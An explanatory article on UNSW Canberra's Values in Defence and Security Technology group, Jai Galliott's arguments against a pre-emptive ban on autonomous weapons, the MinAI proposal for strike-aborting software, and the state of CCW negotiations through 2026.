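# UNSW Canberra's Values in Defence and Security Technology group and its work on military AI ethics

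## What was the Values in Defence and Security Technology group, and who paid for it?

The Values in Defence and Security Technology (VDST) group was a research team at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy (ADFA). Trainee officers of the Australian army, navy and air force study there for their degrees. Jai Galliott, a former navy officer who had taken up the philosophy of military technology, directed the group. He and his colleagues argued against banning autonomous weapons in advance, proposed ways to build legal and ethical limits into them, and surveyed the trainee officers about these weapons. The group's known funding came from the US Department of Defense, a defence research centre set up by the Australian government, and the universities themselves.

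An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Official texts also use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", and campaigners use "killer robot". States have not agreed on a definition, but Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), an ethicist of technology at UNSW Canberra, uses a nearly equivalent one from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 as the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, though the three people who died were not the intended target.

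International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already obliges anyone using a weapon to spare civilians and protected sites such as hospitals. Since 2014, states have discussed whether autonomous weapons need their own rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition that dates from 2012, wants a treaty against them. Australia insists that no new law is necessary, according to SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Powell reports in *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban* that Australia is also spending $1.7 billion on an underwater drone and more than $2 billion on a flying one, both able to carry out strikes.

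Much of the argument is about "meaningful human control", the standard that people must keep real control over each use of force. Nobody has settled how much control is meaningful. In an interview around March 2019 for Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, Galliott said that the Australian military had an "unwritten policy" of keeping a human in the loop. He added that this "comes in degrees", and that the human would end up "very distant from any effect".

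### Value sensitive design

The group promoted its use of value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop for computer systems in the early 1990s. Its premise is that no technology is morally neutral. Designers build values into a machine whether or not they notice, so they should do it deliberately and early.

Boshuijzen-van Burken describes three kinds of work that designers are supposed to cycle through more than once. In the conceptual part, they ask which values are at stake, whose values count, and which value should take priority when two conflict. The device's users count, and so do the other people it affects, whom designers often forget. In the empirical part, designers use interviews, focus groups or observation to learn what these people care about and how they would trade one value against another. In the technical part, they turn the findings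 into features, or work out which values an existing machine already supports or hinders.

Her military example is the safety catch. On an M16 rifle, the safety is a position on the lever that also selects semi-automatic or automatic fire. On Glock and Walther pistols, it is in the trigger, so a full pull releases it. The trigger version prevents accidental shots, which protects the shooter and anyone standing nearby. But it also removes the moment needed to move a lever, which gave some protection to the person being aimed at. An engineer who picks one design over the other has weighed those people's safety against each other, perhaps without thinking about it. In an autonomous weapon, the same sort of choice is less visible because it is in the sensors and their thresholds, which affect, for instance, whether the software is more likely to raise a false alarm or miss a real target.

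Boshuijzen-van Burken has also extended the empirical part to the Australian public through an online survey that UNSW describes as a simplified design game. Players design a drone that drops bombs and an autonomous submarine that clears mines. Each choice moves a cost meter, and when the meter goes into the red, players have to give something up.

Value sensitive design is hard to apply to weapons because secrecy keeps outsiders away from the technology, and military procurement is so slow that the ethicist may have changed jobs before the second round of consultation. Boshuijzen-van Burken, who favours the method, found no published account of anyone applying all three parts of it to an autonomous system.

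### Galliott's book and his change of mind

Galliott's *Military Robots: Mapping the Moral Landscape* preceded the group's design work. The book, which the Australian Army Research Centre's page *Jai Galliott* dates to 2016, is largely about drones and belongs to just war theory, the tradition that asks when a war is justified and how to fight it justly. The philosopher Bradley Strawser had argued that armies have a moral duty to use unmanned aircraft because they keep soldiers out of danger. Galliott thought that any such duty must rest instead on a contract between the state and its military, under which the armed forces must keep seeking weapons that give them an advantage. His reasoning could therefore create a duty to use a robot that helped to win but spared no soldier any risk, while Strawser's would not.

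The reviewer in Drone Wars' *Book Review* found Galliott's book clear and helpful but disputed several of its arguments. Drone Wars is a British group that campaigns against armed drones, though the reviewer wrote the original version for the *Defence Studies Journal*. Galliott had suggested that drones protect their own side less than people claim, since ground crews launch and recover them inside war zones and special forces have to fetch the ones that crash. The reviewer countered that US drones flew from bases in countries such as Djibouti and Kuwait, well away from the fighting, and that the military often destroyed downed aircraft from the air.

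Galliott and the reviewer agreed on a more important point, that drones may shift risk from soldiers to civilians where the strikes land. The reviewer complained that Galliott had stopped there. A war that kills few of a country's own soldiers is easier to support at home, so the shift in risk helps to keep wars going. If that is right, it is also a problem for the contract argument, because a duty to acquire every advantage could leave citizens with more war and little more security.

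The last chapter addresses a main argument for banning autonomous weapons, which is that nobody can be held responsible when one kills unjustly. Galliott answered that responsibility can "be distributed amongst human and non-human agents". The reviewer called this "something of a simplistic response", and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Galliott had pointed out earlier that analysts, lawyers, commanders and operators all take part in a drone strike, which reduces each person's responsibility. Giving a share to a machine, which no court can punish, seems likely to reduce it further.

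By the time of the book, Galliott had left the movement to ban autonomous weapons. He had signed an open letter calling on governments to ban them pre-emptively, and had vocally supported the campaign against killer robots and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group with the same aim. He told Computerworld that he had a "radical change in opinion" in 2015, and he came to regret what he now called "fearmongering". He said he changed his mind because a ban was never going to happen, so it made more sense to work with the people building the weapons.

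### What the group offered, and to whom

Neither UNSW's brochures for the group nor Galliott's biographies give a founding date. The group existed by 2018, when the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, West Point, made Galliott a fellow for 2018–19 and listed him as the group's leader. He was then working on a $1 million project for the US Department of Defense about soldiers' tolerance for autonomous systems. UNSW's brochure *Value-Sensitive Design* describes a $1 million study of the ethics and law of American drone development, and its brochure *Value-Sensitive Design of Trusted Systems* describes one on trusted autonomous systems in general. These are probably three descriptions of the same grant.

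UNSW advertised the group as Australia's "first and only team dedicated to inserting specific organisational values" into military and security products. It said clients would get technology that people would not misuse or leave unused. It also offered help with regulation, up to the level of the United Nations, and with the press, saying the team had experience of "positively managing the media's coverage" and could limit "negative PR".

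UNSW's description is a sales pitch and shouldn't be held to the standard of a journal article, but the "organisational values" it mentions are the client's, while the method is supposed to consider everyone the technology affects. Boshuijzen-van Burken makes a related complaint about other scholars who would consult mainly military people, since gaining public acceptance would presumably require knowing the public's values. UNSW also called the method "proven to yield better design outcomes", which is hard to believe for autonomous weapons, at least, because she could not find a single completed case.

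The brochures list three partners: the Australian and US defence departments and Trusted Autonomous Systems, a government-backed research centre. An older copy of UNSW's *Shaping technology around the human experience*, a web page that reuses the group's wording, adds the Australian Defence Force, the Modern War Institute and an Oxford centre on technology and global affairs. Galliott held fellowships at the last two, and those partnerships may have consisted only of his fellowships.

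The brochures describe an international team of ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, cognitive scientists and engineers, many with security clearances, but name only Galliott. The only other documented member is Austin Wyatt, a research associate who studied how autonomous weapons might disrupt South-East Asia. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Galliott and Wyatt list the group as their affiliation and place it in the School of Engineering and Information Technology.

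### The $9 million project

On 1 March 2019 the University of Queensland announced a five-year, $9 million study of ethics and law in autonomous defence systems (*Ethics meet machines in Australian-first*). Galliott was to lead it with Rain Liivoja, a legal scholar at Queensland. The university called the study the world's largest investment in the social dimension of military robotics.

The money came partly through Trusted Autonomous Systems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons* explains that the government launched this centre in 2017, with A$50 million over seven years, to connect the military, arms companies and universities. Computerworld reported that the two universities were contributing $3.5 million between them. The remaining $5.5 million presumably came from the centre. The figure of $5 million that also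 circulated at the time looks like the same share, rounded down. How the two campuses divided the total is not public.

Liivoja wanted to clarify what law and ethics forbid such systems to do, and to find where autonomy might help forces obey the law. Galliott talked more about design. The researchers would survey Defence personnel, set up an advisory board on ethical questions, and have ethicists and lawyers work beside the programmers while a weapon was still being designed. His example was a tank whose cameras pick out a person with a weapon and aim the gun, which raises the question of whether the crew should see a percentage for the software's confidence or just a green box. A box might encourage "automation bias", in which soldiers shoot at whatever the machine suggests. Software might also be trained to recognise ambulances and hospitals and warn soldiers about them, an idea close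 to the group's MinAI proposal for software that can only stop an attack.

Galliott's former allies strongly criticised the research. Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch and the campaign for a ban, called it "doomed" because it assumed that engineers could program ethics and the laws of war into machines, which AI experts widely believed would never happen. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at Galliott's own university, was "severely disappointed" that the university was spending so much on this part of the problem. He worried that autonomous weapons would carry out any order, "however evil it was", and would reach the black market once somebody built them. That worry would remain even if the programming worked, because ethical limits installed by Australian engineers would not constrain copies built without them.

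Galliott put the backlash down to "a very small subset of people who are absolute pacifist peaceniks". That does not answer either critic, and it underrates the opposition. An Ipsos poll from December 2018 found 59 per cent of Australians against lethal autonomous weapons and 15 per cent in favour. The poll covered the weapons, not research into their ethics, so it cannot show that the public disliked the project, but it does show that opposition to the weapons went well beyond a small group of pacifists. Galliott gave a better reply elsewhere in the same interview, when he said that preventing some lethal accidents would be worthwhile even if the work achieved nothing else. Wareham's objection is much weaker against a machine that only has to recognise an ambulance.

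SafeGround, an Australian humanitarian organisation that belongs to Stop Killer Robots, is concerned more broadly about universities that take defence money. Byrne (2020), in *Universities, Autonomy and Defence*, accepted that some joint work, such as on automatic take-off and landing, is harmless, but warned that a university without a clear policy could end up contributing to killer robots. Stanley (2025), in *Degrees of Defence*, found it almost impossible to trace the funding because Australia has no central public database of it. She discusses UNSW Canberra but doesn't mention Galliott's group, whose $1 million American grant has been described in three different ways, which lends some support to her point.

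The results of the $9 million are easier to see in Queensland than in Canberra. The project record, University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*, runs from January 2019 to June 2024 and lists only the two leaders. University of Queensland's *Research Papers* lists the work of Liivoja's research group, including six reports from 2023 and 2024 and dozens of articles on questions such as whether an uncrewed vessel is legally a ship, how much human intervention an autonomous attack requires, and whether a manufacturer should be liable when a system fails. The university does not indicate which of these the project funded. Liivoja also co-wrote a case study on developing a trustworthy autonomous system, the closest item on the list to the promised work alongside engineers.

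The research reached the military most visibly in the legal review of weapons, the check that a state makes before it adopts a new one. Liivoja and four colleagues wrote the report of an expert meeting on the subject in Sydney in April 2024. The Australian Defence Force's own lawyers convened the meeting, with experts from eight states, according to *Weapons* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024). Galliott's side of the partnership is less well documented. The Queensland list includes one chapter, by Liivoja and Natalia Jevglevskaja, from a 2021 volume that Galliott co-edited. It is unclear whether the advisory board ever met.

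### After 2020

The last dated publication known to carry the group's name is Galliott and Wyatt's winter 2020 article on their survey of more than 800 trainee officers. Galliott co-edited that 2021 volume and was a fellow of the Royal Society of NSW in the same year. UNSW's *Shaping technology around the human experience*, as it appeared online in September 2026, repeats the group's claim to be the "first and only team" of its kind but mentions neither the group nor Galliott. It lists two other researchers, Max Cappuccio and Keith Joiner, but that does not establish that either belonged to the group. No known source says that the group closed.

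Military ethics research at UNSW Canberra is now based in a different group, the Military Ethics Research Lab and Innovation Network (MERLIN), which opened in November 2023 under the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, with Boshuijzen-van Burken and Ned Dobos as associate directors. UNSW's *MERLIN* gives the lab's purpose as empirical research into what affects ethical decisions in real military settings. Its projects include studies of how thermal imaging and "death symbols" affect those decisions. Its network extends to military academies in several countries and includes Strawser, whose argument about drones Galliott had disputed.

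In 2024 a team under Baker won a multi-million-dollar contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help develop measures of whether autonomous systems are ethically ready for use, according to UNSW's *Professor Deane-Peter Baker*. American defence money therefore still funds work on this question at the campus. UNSW does not present MERLIN as the VDST group's successor, and Baker works in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences, while Galliott's group was in the engineering school. The clearest link between the two is Boshuijzen-van Burken, who wrote about value sensitive design for autonomous weapons with a grant from Trusted Autonomous Systems before she helped run MERLIN.

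## Why did its researchers oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, and what did they propose instead?

Galliott's case against a ban was mainly practical. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- The states best able to build autonomous weapons will not agree to ban them.
- Human control comes in degrees, so a ban has no obvious place to start.
- Engineers will go on building these weapons, and an ethicist who works with them can prevent some deaths.
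- Therefore ethicists do more good by helping with the design than by protesting.

Even if all of this is right, it only shows how ethicists should spend their time, not that a ban would be bad. People can also give advice and support a ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, published a guide for states on the legal review of new weapons in 2006 and also calls for a treaty on autonomous ones. An adviser also has less power than a treaty, because a client can ignore the advice. To oppose a ban on principle, Galliott and his colleagues had to show that the usual reasons for one were weak.

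### Human control

Campaigners for a ban rely heavily on "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. They worry that an army that lets a computer choose targets has given up control of the weapon. In *Understanding AI and Autonomy* (2021), Galliott and the legal scholar Tim McFarland questioned whether this is a good argument against "killer robots".

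The researchers argued that people still control a weapon that picks its own targets, because people wrote and tested the program it follows. That control is just exercised earlier. A commander also decides whether and where to switch the weapon on. The law of war places its duties on these people and already forbids a weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target, so the researchers thought that requiring human control to be "meaningful" would add little.

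Existing weapons give the argument some support. The Phalanx gun, which Australian destroyers carry, is designed to detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself because a sailor would be too slow. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would outlaw it, and few campaigners want that.

However, people can control how a weapon behaves in general without controlling a particular attack. The programmer can't know who will walk past the sensor, and the commander may not either. The Phalanx is tolerable largely because it fires at fast objects approaching a warship, usually over open water. The same amount of human involvement would be far more dangerous in a city. Control comes in degrees, but governments can still set limits, as they do for speed.

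### Baker's comparison with mercenaries and dogs

Deane-Peter Baker, Galliott's colleague on the campus, responded to the moral objections in a chapter, *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), and a book, *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022). He had previously written about the ethics of private military contractors, and he noticed that critics of autonomous weapons were repeating many of the complaints made about contractors after the 2003 invasion of Iraq: that they were unreliable, hard to control and accountable to nobody, and that they killed for the wrong reasons. If these complaints don't justify banning all contractors, they don't by themselves justify banning all autonomous weapons. He also compares autonomous weapons to military dogs, which act on their own senses and can't explain themselves, yet armies use them without much protest.

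Baker begins with trust and reliability. People have long suspected that mercenaries will run away or change sides, and a robot may malfunction. Neither has to be perfect, though. An army can test a dog or a machine and then use it only for jobs it has done well. This is the strongest part of the comparison, but it fails for mass-produced weapons. A badly trained dog can't be copied, but a software fault is present in every copy of a weapon, and thousands of copies could make the same mistake on the same day.

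The comparison with dogs and mercenaries suggests that whoever sends the agent out remains responsible for it. We can blame a commander for a machine as we blame a handler for a dog. Mercenaries fit less well because they can go to prison themselves. In 2014 an American jury convicted four Blackwater guards over the killing of civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. President Trump pardoned them in 2020, so contractors are not reliably punished, but they can at least be tried. With an autonomous weapon, the blame has to go to people who may have neither chosen the victim nor foreseen the error. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would sometimes be unfair to blame any of them.

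Baker then argues that a war doesn't become unjust because one of the soldiers fights for pay, and that the intentions that matter most are those of the people who order the attack. This is a reply to the objections that mercenaries supposedly kill for money and that machines have no motive at all. The comparison with dogs is meant to answer the objection that being killed by a machine violates human dignity because the machine doesn't understand the worth of a human life. A dog doesn't understand it either, and few people conclude that armies should stop using dogs.

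Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) contains the best reply to this. Sparrow, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Galliott once supported, thinks the case for letting machines choose targets, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually admit. He objects to autonomous weapons because even in war we owe our enemies a kind of respect, which requires the person who kills to stand in some relation to the person who dies. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not have made any decision about the person it kills, whereas a handler who releases a dog at someone has made a decision about that person.

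Landmines and long-range missiles also kill people nobody has looked at, so Sparrow's argument either counts against much of modern warfare or needs another reason to single out autonomous weapons. He accepts that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, which makes his position less absolute. But conventions matter in war, and a treaty is one way to establish them.

Another difficulty for Baker is that international law treats mercenaries unfavourably. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions denies them the right to be prisoners of war, and a 1989 UN convention forbids states to recruit them. The main document on private military companies, by contrast, is the 2008 Montreux Document, which restates existing law and is not legally binding. The history of hired soldiers therefore offers a precedent for prohibition as well as for voluntary guidance.

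### The Oxford volume and the claim that machines would fight better

Baker's chapter and the one on human control both appeared in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an Oxford University Press collection that Galliott edited with the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh and the law professor Jens David Ohlin. The editors thought the public had heard a one-sided account of killer robots, and they titled their introduction "An Effort to Balance the Lopsided Autonomous Weapons Debate".

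The book opens with MacIntosh's moral defence of autonomous weapons, followed by chapters from Baker and from McFarland and Galliott. The next chapters propose ways to limit and design the weapons, including MinAI, and examine what people think of them. Later chapters cover responsibility, the decision to go to war, and the risk that the weapons will prove uncontrollable. Galliott wrote or co-wrote five of the seventeen chapters, so the book mostly counters the campaign for a ban. But one contributor, Alex Leveringhaus, is a well-known sceptic about autonomous weapons.

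It also includes *The Better Instincts of Humanity*, a chapter by Natalia Jevglevskaja and Rain Liivoja that examines humanitarian arguments for arms control but does not argue for a ban. They point out that people have often disagreed about whether a new weapon was inhumane or would reduce suffering. In the 1920s, for example, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane defended mustard gas as kinder than high explosive. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja thought diplomats were paying too much attention to the risks of autonomous weapons and too little to their possible benefits.

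Defenders of autonomous weapons mainly argue that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do because they don't get frightened, tired or vengeful. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz reply that people have also committed atrocities without passion. Systematic killers sort people into categories and kill them by category, which makes the victims seem worth less and the killers feel less responsible. An autonomous weapon also has to classify people before it can attack them, and it leaves its operators little to decide. This history shows that removing anger from killing doesn't guarantee restraint, though it doesn't prove that machines would be worse than soldiers with rifles, who have also committed many massacres.

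Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025) object even to weapons that obey the law better than people do. This objection is harder for defenders to answer because better engineering can't resolve it. One reason to take it seriously is that the law permits a lot of killing that soldiers sometimes refuse to do. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The shot would have been legal, so even perfect obedience to the law would not have stopped a machine from taking it. Machines might save lives by never committing atrocities and take others by never showing mercy, and nobody has the evidence to determine which effect would be larger.

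### Wyatt on Southeast Asia and Australia

Austin Wyatt was more interested in who would get autonomous weapons than in whether they are wrong. In *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion* (2021), he studied how they could spread through Southeast Asia. He drew on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and reorganisation, so few countries have them. Much of the technology in autonomous weapons comes from civilian industry, which makes it cheaper and harder to restrict. Smaller states could therefore narrow the gap with much stronger ones.

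This could help them deter a large neighbour, but it would also put more uncrewed ships and aircraft into disputed waters, where one side's software may react to the other's in ways that neither side expects. Commanders may also take risks with a machine that they wouldn't take with a crew. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it within days. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved retaliatory strikes before calling them off. It was easier to back down because nobody had died, but the lack of a crew may also have made these incidents easier to start.

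Wyatt and Galliott proposed regional norms to stop encounters like these from escalating by accident. In their chapter in the Oxford volume, they treat agreement among neighbours as a way to make progress while the global talks are stuck. The region already had voluntary models. Navies in the western Pacific adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea in 2014, and Southeast Asian defence ministers agreed on guidelines for military aircraft in 2018. Such rules restrict a state much less than giving up a weapon would, so they are easier to agree on, but they don't protect people from deliberate attacks by autonomous weapons.

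Wyatt and Galliott examined an "offset strategy" for Australia. The term comes from American defence planning and means using technology to make up for an opponent's greater numbers. The United States did this with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Australia is a middle power with a small population and a very long coastline, and trusted autonomous systems would let it field more force than its recruits alone could provide.

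The offset strategy is in tension with Wyatt's own work on how autonomous weapons spread. If the weapons are cheap enough for most of Southeast Asia to acquire, Australia's advantage may not last, and its purchases give its neighbours a reason to buy their own. The regional norms would then have to limit a spread that the strategy had helped to cause.

### What states have decided

As Galliott predicted, states have not agreed on a ban, but they have made more progress than his prediction might suggest. Under the CCW, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible "elements" of an agreement, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026.

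The most detailed account of the result is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The text defines autonomous weapons largely in the usual way but excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the text, states should limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, be able to shut the weapon down where feasible, and guard against automation bias. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine, which conflicts with Galliott's earlier suggestion that human and non-human agents might share it.

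The agreement also weakens the complaint that nobody can say what human control involves. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, where the American delegate singled out the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose its form, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC objected that the text mostly restated existing law. The text omitted a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, despite broad support. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

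On 29 October the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva the following month went badly. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's speaking rights. The members never adopted an agenda. They also arrived with very different plans, 日本時事新聞 reports. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, while Austria, Brazil,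 New Zealand and four other states wanted a draft treaty protocol within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the members told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to report in 2028. This goes further than the group's previous task, which was to list the elements of an instrument. Rauf said they avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting in March 2027. It will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so two more years of work could still end with a non-binding document. According to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler,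 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

### Australia's position and Galliott's prediction

Australia has long opposed a new treaty. SafeGround's *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020) records the government's view that a ban was premature. In 2023 Australia told the General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe", much as it had been saying for a decade, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It preferred voluntary measures, such as an American declaration on responsible military AI. The policy therefore seems to be older than the VDST group, whose arguments fit the policy but did not cause it.

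In May 2025 Australia, speaking for itself and 20 other countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, said that a process outside the CCW's expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). Not all of these countries opposed a treaty. By September 2026 France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations. Australia was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution.

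Liivoja's research group at the University of Queensland has also criticised the policy, telling a parliamentary inquiry that Defence's policy on AI "has been confused and convoluted", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. The group suggested that Australia could do more with its allies on regulating autonomous weapons. Galliott's partners on the $9 million project thus saw more room for regulation than he had predicted.

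That prediction looks sound if a ban means a treaty that the United States and Russia join, but it is weaker as a general claim about banning weapons in advance. The CCW's members agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war, and 111 states have joined that protocol. But blinding lasers were much less useful to armies than autonomous weapons are, and the fighting in Ukraine has made drones central to military planning.

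A majority of states could also write their own treaty outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks supporters are increasingly ready to do this if the CCW stays blocked. The treaty would bind only the states that joined, so an Australian government could reasonably worry about giving up weapons that China and Russia kept. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty for a similar reason after Russia invaded Ukraine. But the landmine treaty led many countries to destroy their stockpiles, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

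The choice is also wider than Galliott's argument implies. The peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found that governments privately weigh more options than whether to negotiate a binding treaty, though the public debate can make that seem the only question. The ICRC's proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Someone could agree with Galliott that states will never ban the whole category and still support such a treaty and help engineers design the weapons that remained legal.

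## Can ethical limits be built into a weapon?

Galliott argued that engineers can already build some ethical limits into a weapon, as long as the limits are narrow. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposed "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, which is software that can stop an attack but never start one. Jason Scholz, an electrical engineer, was then chief scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems, the centre that helped to fund the 2019 project. He also led research on autonomy at Defence's science agency and held an adjunct chair at ADFA.

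### How MinAI would work

A person chooses the target and orders the strike, as with any guided missile. The planners also specify which protected things they expect to be there. As the missile approaches, its software checks the camera image for emblems such as the red cross, for people who are surrendering, and for people too badly wounded to fight. Engineers can also load the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites. If the software detects something protected that the planners did not expect, it aborts the strike. It also keeps a log for investigators to review.

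The object must be unexpected because the law of war sometimes permits an attack close to a protected site, and the planners may already have weighed the harm. If the software stopped every such attack, an army could protect its tanks by parking them next to a clinic. But this condition also means that MinAI prevents mistakes and not deliberate crimes, since a commander who wants to hit a hospital can mark it as expected.

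Ethical limits built into a weapon might prevent mistakes like the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The hospital's coordinates were on a no-strike list, but the gunship's crew had taken off without the list and fired on the wrong building, killing 42 people. A weapon with its own copy of the coordinates could have stopped the attack without image recognition.

MinAI would do much less for ordinary civilians, who don't wear emblems. Galliott and Scholz want to prevent cases like the 1999 bombing at Grdelica in Serbia, where a guided bomb hit a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrived. A train has no protective emblem or fixed location, so the software would have to recognise trains, then buses and so on, and each addition would make the system less minimal.

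### The alternative, MaxAI

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with "maximally-just AI" (MaxAI), which would reason about the full range of what ethics permits in an attack. Their example of MaxAI is the "ethical governor" that the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues described in 2009. The robot's tactical software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are written as logical constraints. The robot may fire only if no constraint forbids the attack and at least one requires it. The governor must also assess whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate.

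Deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a bridge is much harder than recognising a red cross in a picture, and people disagree about the answer. Galliott and Scholz feared that a program that tried to make such decisions would introduce fatal errors of its own, especially where interests conflict. They also worried that nobody could easily explain a neural network's decisions, and that soldiers who relied on one would get worse at making moral decisions themselves. They concluded that armies have a duty to build MinAI, while MaxAI is at best optional and might even be unethical.

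Their practical objections to MaxAI are weaker now that AI has improved so much. They cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016, and crashes involving self-driving cars as evidence that AI could not cope with open environments. They also doubted that a powerful enough computer would fit into a disposable weapon. Their objection about proportionality is no weaker, because better software does not settle how much a life should count.

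MinAI can also easily turn into MaxAI. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), Kate Devitt, a philosopher at Trusted Autonomous Systems, imagines a child walking into a building after someone has fired a missile at it. Aborting the strike would only be a veto. But Devitt then asks about a weapon that compares the harm from hitting each corner of the building and picks the less harmful one. That might save lives too, but the weapon would now be choosing where to strike.

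### What the errors would cost

Galliott and Scholz gave no error rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an air force plans 1,000 strikes, five of which would hit a protected object that nobody expected. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these objects would prevent four or five of the errors (5 × 0.9 = 4.5). If it also raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other 995 strikes, it would abort about 20 lawful ones.

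That makes about 24 aborted strikes, of which fewer than one in five would have been a real mistake. The crews would mostly experience MinAI as a fault and would probably ask for a way to switch it off. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45 per cent for right and wrong aborts to be equally common. Engineers could lower it that far by making the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more hospitals.

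Whether averting four or five disasters justifies losing 20 strikes depends on the targets. An air force can bomb an empty depot tomorrow instead, but it may get only one chance to hit a launcher that is about to fire at a city. A missile in flight also has to come down somewhere, so the designers need a safe way to abort. Value sensitive design is supposed to make these trade-offs explicit.

### Legal review under Article 36

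Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) states that Australia has committed to such reviews for every new weapon. The official 1987 commentary extends the duty to existing weapons when a modification alters their function, so adding MinAI to a missile would require a new review.

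Reviewers usually examine a weapon's technical performance and assume that people will decide how to use it. With MinAI, they would also have to examine the software's decisions. In her chapter in Galliott's Oxford volume, Devitt tries to make such reviews more systematic by asking when a machine's belief counts as knowledge. She describes a tank crew whose data feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there. The crew's belief is true and they have good reason to trust the feed, but they don't know that civilians are there, because they would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Reviewers could test MinAI on the same principle by running a scene with and without the red cross and checking that the alarm depends on the emblem.

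Galliott and Scholz wanted MinAI to become a recommended standard in these reviews, with states sharing code and data so that poorer countries could afford it. They found a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, whose signatories agreed to consult again when science improved their weapons. But under Article 36 a state only has to check whether a weapon is unlawful, not whether a safer version exists, so a missile without MinAI would still pass. States don't have to publish their reviews, and few do. A binding standard would need the kind of new international rule that the Australian government considers unnecessary.

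### Jamming, false emblems and altered images

An enemy may damage or jam the weapon's sensor. Galliott and Scholz reply that hospitals don't do this, so MinAI doesn't need to protect an object that defends itself this way. This argument works for an isolated target but fails when an air defence unit near a hospital blinds a missile that is heading for the hospital by mistake.

An enemy may also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. This is illegal. Galliott and Scholz classify it as perfidy under Article 37, but using the emblem merely as a shield fits better under Article 38's ban on improper use. They suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Once planners know that an emblem is false, they can order the strike again with the weapon programmed to allow for it. A false emblem therefore protects each target only once, though a mobile target such as a truck may escape before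 the second strike.

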